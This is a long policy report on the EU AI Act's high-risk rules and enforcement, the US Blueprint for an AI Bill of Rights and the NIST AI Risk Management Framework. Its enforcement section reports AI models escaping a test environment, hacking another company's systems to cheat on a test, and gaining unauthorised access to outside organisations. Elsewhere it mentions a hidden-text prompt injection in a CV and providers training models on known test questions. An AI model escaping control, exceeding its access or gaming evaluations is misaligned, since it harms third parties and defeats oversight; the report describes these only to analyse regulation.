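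The firm could start by submitting identical CVs under different names, which needs no sensitive data about real people. This would show whether the tool reacts to names, but not whether it marks people down for career breaks, which women have more often than men. The permission to use sensitive data used to cover only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers and other systems and models, so the employer could run its own checks, though Article 4a doesn't require it to.

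### Conformity assessment

The firm must show that the tool meets these requirements before selling it. The provider does this itself, without an outside check, for recruitment and every other area of Annex III except biometrics. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in the EU database. Providers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they fully apply the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, an independent body must carry out the assessment.

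For AI in regulated products, manufacturers follow the assessment procedure in the product's own safety law, with the AI requirements added. If that law lets a manufacturer rely on standards, the Omnibus clarifies that the manufacturer doesn't have to choose an outside assessor just because its product contains high-risk AI.

A substantially modified system needs a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original one. If a firm puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once the firm significantly changes the design. According to the recitals, selling one unit before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. The exemption applies to deployers as well as providers, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

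This rewards companies for releasing products early and then leaving them unchanged. Makers of generative tools may benefit less than others, because they tend to replace the underlying model every few months, and a new model would often count as a significant change.

### Requirements that depend on someone else's model

Some of the requirements are no harder to meet for a firm that builds on another company's model than for one that builds its own. The firm can log every ranking, write honest instructions and design a screen that shows recruiters the CV beside the score. Requirements that concern the model's inner workings or how it was developed are harder to meet.

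Data governance is the clearest example. The firm can't examine the trillions of words the laboratory used to train its model, and the laboratory's standard documentation need not describe how it looked for bias. The Act may not require the firm to examine the training data. Article 10 applies to that data only where a system uses techniques that involve training models, and for other systems it covers only the data used for testing. But it isn't clear which rule applies when a firm does no training itself and builds its product on a model its supplier trained. A firm that fine-tunes the model is at least responsible for the data it adds. In either case, thorough testing of the finished tool is the best evidence of fairness the firm can produce by itself.

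Robustness is difficult for a similar reason. An applicant can hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. The firm can strip out hidden text and check for suspicious instructions, but if the model readily follows such instructions, only the laboratory can retrain it. Human oversight is also weak if the recruiter relies on the tool's reason for each ranking, because that reason may be fluent but not reflect how the model arrived at the ranking.

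If the laboratory replaces the model behind its online service, the firm's test results no longer describe the model in use. The firm's contract should therefore require a fixed version and advance notice of changes. The firm could instead download an open model, which nobody can alter remotely, but it may then have no one to ask for help. Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The developer of an open general-purpose model is therefore expected to reach agreements with companies it may never have heard of. That seems unworkable without standard terms published alongside the model.

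### What the employer must do

The employer's main duty under Article 26 is to use the tool according to its instructions. The employer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, which is much more than Article 4 now requires. A junior recruiter who can see that a ranking is wrong but isn't allowed to depart from it would lack the necessary authority.

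If the employer controls the tool's input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor how the tool performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

An employer must also tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Before using such a system on its existing staff, for example to decide promotions, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives, though the Act does not require their consent. Article 2 lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

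### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how their use of a system could affect people's fundamental rights. *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this duty to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for every listed use except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A town council or a company running a public service would have to carry out the assessment if it used the same CV-ranking tool, but an ordinary private employer would not.

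The council would describe how it uses the tool, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, and which harms they could suffer. It would also explain how its staff oversee the tool and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It must finish the assessment before it first uses the tool and update it when circumstances change. Under the provisions reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, it can rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases, including one by the provider, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus also lets it reuse relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment.

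The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). It follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a notice on who must do the assessment and when. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once it is final, and an online version should make it easier to fill in.

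A common form will let authorities compare assessments, but it could also encourage deployers to fill in boxes without much thought. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve an assessment before the deployer goes ahead. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which contributed to the template, interviewed providers and deployers for a report on high-risk AI in 2025. Its director, Sirpa Rautio, called assessing these risks "good practice and good for business". Some private employers may agree and assess the risks voluntarily. If they don't, their applicants will depend largely on the software firm's risk assessment, written without knowing who applies to that employer or how its recruiters use the scores.

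## How the EU enforces the Act

The European Commission and the member states share enforcement of the AI Act. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, often bodies that already regulate other products, supervise most AI systems.

Since the Omnibus amended Article 75, the AI Office has also had exclusive responsibility for two kinds of AI system. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model, where the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the model and the system. The second is systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

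| Product or use | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's model | AI Office |
| The laboratory's own chatbot | AI Office |
| The software firm's CV-ranking tool, built on the laboratory's model | National authority |
| A CV-ranking tool made by the laboratory's sister company on the same model | AI Office |
| An employer's use of either ranking tool | National authority |
| An AI assistant built into a very large social network | AI Office |

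National authorities remain responsible for supervising some AI systems even if the same company made both the system and the model it uses. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts, and some systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Under this arrangement, an AI lab doesn't have to deal with 27 countries' authorities over one chatbot, and the same officials can examine both the chatbot and the model inside it. But two nearly identical hiring tools can have different supervisors, depending on who owns the companies that made them. If a national authority suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of breaking the rules, it can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

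### National authorities

Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documentation, datasets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone can complain to them. For example, an employee who thinks their employer is illegally using AI to read their emotions could complain now, because the ban on that use already applies.

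Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 had designated both. Twelve, including France and Germany, had designated one or published plans, and six had designated neither. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had found only eight countries on the Commission's list of national contact points. The list was out of date, since it omitted Denmark and Finland, whose laws were already in force.

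Governments have organized enforcement very differently. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies. Ireland's regulators know their sectors, but a company that sells one tool to banks and hospitals may have to deal with several of them.

In a country that has not designated a market surveillance authority, the employee in the example has nobody to complain to under the Act. Equality bodies can't easily take its place. All 27 member states have named the authorities that protect fundamental rights, but under the Omnibus those authorities must request a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority. They keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a member state that has not designated a market surveillance authority.

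### Why legislators postponed the high-risk rules

The EU postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. The two main official reasons were that national authorities and technical standards were not in place on time. Without the standards, the software firm would have had to decide for itself by August 2026 how much bias testing was enough, and perhaps repeat the work when the standards appeared. The EU concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than it could justify. The European Commission says that consultations throughout 2025 revealed these problems.

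The businesses that lobbied for a pause had a reasonable case, since companies can't sensibly build products to requirements before anyone has written the details. The objection is that high-risk systems will go on ranking and scoring people while nobody has a duty under the Act to test them. The Commission and many governments also caused part of the delay by missing their deadlines.

Another drawback of the postponement is that it gives companies longer to launch systems that will qualify for the exemption for existing products. Under the old timetable, a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day, but now it may not have to comply until its provider redesigns it.

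Legislators postponed the requirements on accuracy and data quality together with employers' duty to tell job applicants when they use a high-risk system to assess them. The lack of technical standards is a good reason to delay the accuracy and data quality requirements, but employers can inform applicants without a standard, so it is a poor reason to delay that duty. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to amend the Act a second time.

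### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. If the AI Office doubts the laboratory's conclusion that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network unaided, it may start with an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can then request the documentation the laboratory was already required to write and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to send such a request, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.

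If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board.

Someone who evaluates a model only through its public chatbot may be unable to tell whether the model lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore lets the European Commission request the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and access to the computers that run it. Testers can get at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record the tests. A provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them.

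The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since few organisations can test frontier models and the laboratories that develop them are their natural customers.

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can tell the model's provider to reduce the risk. It can also tell a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The article requires an evaluation before the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, but a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate".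 A provider could avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

These steps could take months, so the implementing regulation includes a faster procedure. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on the basis of an apparent breach. Keeping a model off the market would have little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

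### Fines

The Commission can fine a model provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 99, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets the limits for prohibited practices at 7 per cent or €35 million.

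| Worldwide turnover | Maximum for breaking the model rules | Maximum for a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million (3 per cent) | €1.4 billion (7 per cent) |
| €200 million | €15 million, because 3 per cent is only €6 million | €35 million, because 7 per cent is only €14 million |

The ceiling for most other breaches involving AI systems, including those of the high-risk requirements, is again 3 per cent or €15 million. For these breaches, the Omnibus limits fines on small mid-cap companies, which are slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized, to the lower of the two figures. Article 101 has no similar rule, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million that trained a general-purpose model could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

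Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must also consider any commitments the provider made in a code of practice, which gives providers another reason to sign one. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to act, but each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to ten years in total.

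The AI Office has some powers over the AI systems it supervises that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if the company resists. If national law requires a court's permission, the court can check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot review whether the inspection is necessary.

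The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs an investigation or ignores a decision about one of these systems. The limit is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover, so a company with annual turnover of €20 billion would face up to about €2.7 million a day.

The AI Office may use what it finds in an inspection for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from an inspection concerning a laboratory's chatbot could probably support a case about the same laboratory's model. But the Office may enter only premises in the EU, and most of the leading laboratories do their main work elsewhere.

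### The first four months

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that in July, days before these powers began, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. They reached the internet and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. OpenAI confirmed the incident, which Stan describes as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's production systems.

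Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler's firm, which represents model providers in the EU, had found the AI Office very cooperative until then. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties.

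The AI Office called each of these letters a "simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request from the Office about an AI system. Article 91 makes no such exception for models, so a provider that ignored one of these letters because it was called "simple" would be taking a risk.

The Commission's public statements then became sharper. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

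By mid-October the AI Office had decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were not enough, and had sent both companies requests about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) lists the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

According to Uuk, when the Commission sent both companies further questions in November, it also asked where the incidents had affected the EU and asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

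As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no fines and no formal finding that a model provider broke the Act. Its only public enforcement steps have been requests for information. This is not surprising after four months, because the Commission must gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Commission may also have to establish first that the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree on whether it does.

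The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, so a laboratory could argue that it has no duties yet for an unreleased model in a test environment because the model is not on the EU market. However, Article 55 supports coverage because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This argument is stronger if the model is already on sale, because the provider then has duties for the model whatever it is doing with a particular copy.

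Reading the exemption to cover every pre-release test would leave a serious gap. Developers often test models for dangerous abilities before their safeguards are finished, so a model that escaped during testing could do more harm than one that escaped after release. If the Court of Justice adopted that reading, the Commission could not close the gap with guidelines, and legislators would have to amend the Act.

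### Checking what providers declare

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. That is roughly one for each model that Epoch AI had found above the systemic-risk compute threshold by mid-2025. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it can hire outside experts. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on annual budget negotiations.

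Staff numbers matter because the Commission relies heavily on what providers report about themselves. The open letter asks the EU to verify these claims and to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories addressed it to the European Council, where the heads of government meet, and the Commission does not appear to have answered publicly.

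The Commission has most of the legal powers it would need to verify providers' claims about their models. It can check a claim about a model's abilities by repeating the provider's tests or by running tests the provider has never seen. Training compute is harder to verify because it can't be calculated from the finished model alone. The weights show how many parameters the model has, but the number of training tokens has to come from the provider's records. The Commission could request those records and compare them with the provider's chip usage and cloud bills. To mislead the Commission, a provider would then have to falsify several sets of documents consistently.

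The Act does not require the AI Office to make such checks routinely. The Office could probably use its power to investigate systemic risks to test every major new model, but 36 people could hardly do that thoroughly. It will have to choose which claims to check, partly based on tips. It has opened a whistleblower tool, and employees may be the only people outside management who know that a reported figure is false.

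## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

In October 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It covers many of the same decisions as the Act's high-risk list, such as who gets a job, a loan or a place at university, but no regulator can fine anyone for ignoring it. It sets out five principles, phrased as what "you" should be able to expect. A much longer technical companion explains how developers, employers and governments could put them into practice.

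Eric Lander, then the office's director, and Alondra Nelson, who led the work, had announced the project a year earlier in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). Officials spent the following year collecting views through panels, public listening sessions and private meetings. Few of the resulting principles were new. Friedler and Selbst note that more than half of the 84 sets of AI principles that researchers analysed in 2019 already included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, which correspond roughly to the Blueprint's five. The companion, which was intended to help put the principles into practice, was more original.

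### One test instead of tiers

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that can "meaningfully" affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services.

The first condition is broad because the Blueprint defines an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation, even in part, to determine outcomes, help people make decisions, collect data or otherwise interact with people. The definition excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage. A spreadsheet that adds up points for public housing applicants therefore meets this condition, even if no one would call it AI.

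The second condition largely determines which systems the Blueprint covers. Rights include privacy, voting and freedom of speech. Opportunities include fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs. Critical resources include health care, government benefits and "non-deceptive information about goods and services". The housing spreadsheet meets this condition, but one that tracks a housing office's stationery does not. At an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), Sorelle Friedler, one of the drafters, explained that the team defined the scope by impact because the underlying technology changes too quickly. Impacts on communities also count, since a system can infer things about people who never gave it any data, for example from where they live or what their friends post.

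A company classifying its product under the AI Act has to answer several questions to find out which duties apply. The Blueprint has a single test, and all five principles apply to every system that meets it. Its appendix gives examples ranging from tenant screening to electricity grid controls, but unlike the AI Act's Annex III, the list is not exhaustive and explicitly allows for systems that don't exist yet. The Blueprint would therefore cover a dangerous new use from the first day. The drawback is that a company can check an exhaustive list more easily than it can decide what "meaningfully" means in the Blueprint's test.

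For the systems it covers, the Blueprint calls for protections proportionate to the possible harm, with extra safeguards in "sensitive domains", including health, employment, education, criminal justice and personal finance. Its technical companion also comes close to banning some practices. For example, it says that nobody should build a system intended to violate other people's safety and that employers should not monitor their staff continuously. In most cases, though, companies must decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

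### The five principles

For each principle, the companion describes harms that have already happened and lists detailed expectations. The table gives one of each.

| Principle | A harm the companion cites | An expectation it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | A model for predicting sepsis, used in hundreds of hospitals, performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms | Test the system in conditions close to real use, and compare it with the procedure it would replace |
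| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | A hiring tool that had learned from a mostly male workforce marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain" | Test for disparities between groups before and during use, and justify in writing any continued use of a system that shows them |
| Data privacy | Breathing machines for sleep apnea sent data to patients' insurers, which could then refuse to pay for the machine | Collect only the data needed for a specific purpose, and get consent again before using it for another |
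| Notice and explanation | A disabled client lost home care, and the lawyer learned only from a witness in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm | Tell people about the system in advance, and explain a decision when it is made or soon afterwards |
| Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | Hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's, and doctors were afraid to override it, so she went without pain relief | Make sure that when a reviewer overrules the system, the new decision takes effect everywhere and the consequences of the old one are reversed |

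### The hiring tool under the Blueprint

The Blueprint covers the CV-ranking tool, since the appendix lists hiring algorithms. Under the first principle, the tool should do at least as well as the recruiters whose work it takes over. Under the second, the software firm should look for proxies, meaning information that correlates closely with a protected characteristic. Career breaks are a likely proxy for sex, so the firm should stop using them in the ranking or at least limit their weight. It should also compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact.

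Under the Blueprint, applicants should know about the hiring tool before they use it or it affects them. The notice should name whoever designed each component, so applicants would learn about the laboratory as well as the software firm. They could also ask for a person to assess them instead, where appropriate, and the employer should not hold the request against them. The AI Act's high-risk rules let the employer's staff override the tool but don't let an applicant opt out of it.

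For sensitive domains such as employment, the companion recommends "fully-transparent models", which people can examine and understand directly. This expectation would probably rule out the tool, because nobody can explain the full behaviour of a large language model in advance. A simple scoring formula could meet it. The introduction to a podcast interview with Nelson, *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do* (2023), describes the Blueprint as mostly unenforceable but transformative if it became law, which is hardly an exaggeration for hiring tools built on language models.

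The Blueprint is much vaguer about who should do all this. It makes the organisation that uses a system responsible for monitoring it for discrimination, but assigns most other expectations to "designers, developers, and deployers" together. The laboratory, the software firm and the employer could each reasonably assume one of the others was checking the training data. This ambiguity is tolerable in a voluntary document, but a law would have to divide the duties among them, as the AI Act does.

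### A chatbot under rules written before ChatGPT

A general chatbot probably falls within the Blueprint's scope too, because a system only needs the potential for a meaningful impact. The same chatbot that gives one user a recipe may wrongly tell another that she doesn't qualify for unemployment benefit, leading her to give up on claiming it.

Some of the expectations suit a chatbot well. Developers should protect people from foreseeable misuse as well as from intended uses, and the companion was already citing "nudification" apps as a harm four years before the EU's ban on them took effect. Other expectations assume a system with one job and a manageable amount of data:

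- Developers should test a system for each specific use, and should not assume that results from one use carry over to another. A chatbot has more uses than anyone could test.
- They should record why each source of data is appropriate for the task. A language model learns from trillions of words and has no single task.
- If people withdraw consent, developers should remove their data from any model derived from it. With a language model, this could mean training it again.
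- An explanation should accurately reflect what led to a decision. A chatbot can nearly always produce a plausible reason, which may not be the real one.

The companion also sets no expectation that developers mark synthetic content, and it has no separate category for models that many other companies build on.

These gaps are understandable, since OpenAI launched ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out. At the Brookings Institution event five days after that launch, the panel discussed tenant screening, job advertisements and facial recognition. Language models came up only when an audience member called them "a very different conversation".

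### Legal status and the exception for the police

The Blueprint is not legally binding. Under its legal disclaimer, it does not change how existing laws should be interpreted, and nobody can rely on it in court against the government. Following its principles also does not protect a company, because doing so may not satisfy existing statutes or the agencies that enforce them.

Under the disclaimer, the principles also do not limit any lawful activity by a government agency, "including law enforcement, national security, or intelligence activities". Police may adjust or withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. For national security and defence, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy points to separate safeguards, such as the Defense Department's AI principles, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible".

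This exception is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The appendix lists predictive policing and real-time facial recognition among the systems that the Blueprint should cover, and the companion mentions that facial recognition can contribute to wrongful arrests. Harlan Yu, who runs the technology and justice group Upturn, said at the Brookings Institution that he was "extremely troubled" by the exception, although he accepted that politics probably required it.

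Jerome Greco, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York, feared it would embolden the police. He described cases in which officers use facial recognition to choose whose picture to include in a photo line-up. If a witness then picks that picture, prosecutors rely on the witness and never present the match as evidence, so the defence gets no hearing to challenge it.

Friedler did not respond to this criticism at the event. The Blueprint justifies the disclaimer on the grounds that law enforcement requires "a balancing of equities" and that agencies remain subject to the courts and to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight. Greco's example is a good answer to this argument, because a court can do little about a tool whose use nobody has to disclose.

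### What it shaped, and what happened after January 2025

The Blueprint had its clearest effect on the federal government's own use of AI. A year later, in Executive Order 14110, the White House listed it among the steps the administration would build on. OMB's March 2024 memorandum then made some of the Blueprint's recommendations compulsory for agencies. For example, the Blueprint advised developers to be willing to abandon a system that tests badly, and the memorandum similarly required agencies to stop using AI if they did not carry out the minimum practices.

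The Blueprint's effect on agencies that regulate private companies is harder to measure. Officials published a long list of agency actions alongside it, including promised guidance from the housing department on tenant screening. But as Yu noted, the list combined new commitments with work agencies were already doing.

In its launch post, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also suggested that policymakers write the measures into law. Some states had passed laws before the Blueprint that the companion uses as models. Idaho requires proof that software for assessing defendants before trial is free of bias, Illinois requires companies to give written notice before they collect biometric data, and California requires warehouses to describe their quotas to workers in writing.

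Nelson hoped the Blueprint would spur Congress to act quickly, according to TIME's *Alondra Nelson*. An audience member at the Brookings Institution cited a precedent, a 1973 government report on computer records that led almost immediately to the Privacy Act of 1974. But four years after the Blueprint, Congress has not passed a comparable law on automated systems.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. In a further order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The Blueprint predated Executive Order 14110 and had no legal force to revoke. It is now in the Biden White House archive. A banner above its companion, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *From Principles to Practice*, marks the companion as historical material "frozen in time".

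Some of the Blueprint's content is still in force for federal agencies. Friedler and Selbst find that OMB's April 2025 memorandum kept part of the civil rights orientation of the memorandum it replaced, along with practices such as testing systems before use and training their operators.

### Too weak or too broad

Civil rights advocates mostly liked the Blueprint's content but regretted that it was not binding. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, thought agencies that cared about a problem would probably write better rules than a general AI law could, because they know their sectors, but that the others would write none. He had seen very little agency work on insurance or access to education and almost none on policing. Nearly all agencies had also ignored an executive order from the first Trump administration asking them to set out their powers over algorithms, he recalled,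 so a white paper is unlikely to make them act.

Friedler replied that the drafters did not claim the principles were new, but wanted to give them White House backing and offer people practical steps. She added that agencies were already acting under their existing powers, that testing and monitoring are standard practice in software engineering, and that companies could gain a competitive advantage from AI that people trust. The last argument is convincing for testing, since companies generally want their products to work, but less convincing for the opt-out, which would cost an employer money and mainly help applicants, who are not its customers.

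Republicans and business groups had nearly the opposite complaint. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP's AI Bill of Rights* reports that in January 2023 House committee chairmen Frank Lucas and James Comer wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's new framework on how to define AI and what makes it trustworthy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Director Prabhakar, OSTP* also criticised the definitions, and objected that the only formal request for information was about biometrics, not AI in general.

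Arati Prabhakar, who by then directed the office, answered that the Blueprint could not contradict NIST's definition of AI because it did not adopt a definition of AI and covered automated systems more broadly. Her letter appears in FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends 'conflicting' AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. In *Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson at the Launch*, Nelson (2023) had already called the two documents "complementary" because the Blueprint dealt with one category of risk, threats to people's rights.

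Prabhakar is right, but concedes that the Blueprint extends well beyond AI, despite its title. One of the companion's examples is a Colorado benefits system that shut out people who had no smartphone. There is a good reason for this breadth, because losing benefits is just as bad when the software is simple. But it means that a small charity with a scoring spreadsheet faces the same five principles as a company with a language model, and has to judge for itself what would be proportionate.

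NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, while the Blueprint starts from what people are entitled to expect. The difference is smaller in practice, because the Blueprint's technical companion sometimes allows an organisation to keep using a system with a known disparity if it documents a justification. Both documents were voluntary, so a company that found them incompatible could follow either one without breaking any rule.

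## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework less than four months after the Blueprint. The framework describes how an organisation can find the risks of its own AI, measure them and decide what to do about them.

### Risk without tiers

NIST defines risk by likelihood and consequence, much as the AI Act does, but it does not sort uses into categories. It leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, within any limits set by laws and industry rules. Where there are no such rules, NIST advises organisations to set a "reasonable" tolerance but does not define "reasonable".

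NIST does not set risk tiers in the framework because acceptable risk depends heavily on context and the framework has to serve every sector. A translation program that makes an occasional mistake may be fine in a hotel but dangerous in an emergency room. Tiers are easier to write for one industry. For example, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, includes illustrative risk tiers in its guidance for bank examiners (OCC (2026)).

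NIST's one outer limit is that development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is already happening, significant harm is imminent or a catastrophic risk is present. They should not resume until the organisation can manage the risk. However, the organisation itself judges whether it has reached this limit.

NIST acknowledges that these risks are hard to measure. Experts do not agree on reliable methods, laboratory results may not hold in real use, and a developer and its customer may measure the same risk differently. An organisation that cannot measure a risk should not conclude that it is either low or high.

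### Seven characteristics to balance

Suppose a state benefits agency wants a chatbot, built on the laboratory's model, to answer the public's questions about unemployment benefit. OMB's rules bind only federal agencies, so the state agency is free to use the framework or not. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

| Characteristic | What it could mean for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | It answers correctly, including when people ask unclear questions |
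| Safe | It does not give harmful advice to someone in distress |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from failures |
| Accountable and transparent | People know they are using AI, and a named official answers for its mistakes |
| Explainable and interpretable | Staff can find out how it produced an answer, and users can see why the answer applies to them |
| Privacy-enhanced | It collects and reveals no more personal information than necessary |
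| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It works as well in Spanish as in English |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. These characteristics can conflict. For example, an agency's chatbot that asks about someone's earnings and work history will give better answers but reduce that person's privacy. Analysis can show the agency how much accuracy it would lose by protecting privacy, but not which of the two matters more.

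### From a false statement to a decision

The framework divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing a result the organisation should achieve. NIST says they are not a checklist, and organisations can choose among them. Most would start with govern and then map, but they should return to earlier steps as they learn more.

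The benefits agency's main worry is that the chatbot will wrongly tell people that they don't qualify for benefits. Under the **govern** function, the agency's leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, decide who will test the chatbot and who can switch it off, and plan for failures in the laboratory's model.

Under **map**, staff work out how the harm could happen. For example, someone who has just lost their job asks whether part-time work disqualifies them, gets a confident but wrong answer, and never applies. Staff use public incident reports and the experience of similar services to estimate how likely this is and how badly it would harm the person. They also record the agency's tolerance, which here is 3 wrong refusals for every 1,000 eligible people who ask. At this stage the agency could decide that a chatbot is the wrong tool and improve its application form instead.

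Under **measure**, caseworkers write 2,000 realistic questions that eligible people might ask, with spelling mistakes and missing details. The chatbot wrongly turns away 24 of them, or 12 per 1,000. At that rate, if 50,000 eligible people used it each month, it would mislead about 600.

Under **manage**, the agency can mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The rate of these mistakes is four times the agency's tolerance, so the agency withholds the chatbot. Developers then change it to quote the official rules and pass doubtful cases to a caseworker. The revised chatbot makes one such mistake on 2,000 new questions. The agency can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 2.4 per 1,000, so it releases the chatbot. It documents the remaining risk, monitors real conversations, and gives people a way to challenge an answer.

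A second agency with a tolerance of 15 per 1,000 could have released the first version and followed the framework just as faithfully. That might even have been the better decision, because the chatbot would have been an improvement if the agency's telephone staff wrongly turned away 20 people per 1,000. NIST recommends comparing AI with human performance, but warns that this is hard to do systematically because AI and people do tasks differently.

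The weakness is that the agency sets the risk tolerance even though applicants bear the loss. NIST wants organisations to consult affected communities about their assessments, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an agency that tolerates more risk can also consult less.

### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

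| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content presented with confidence |
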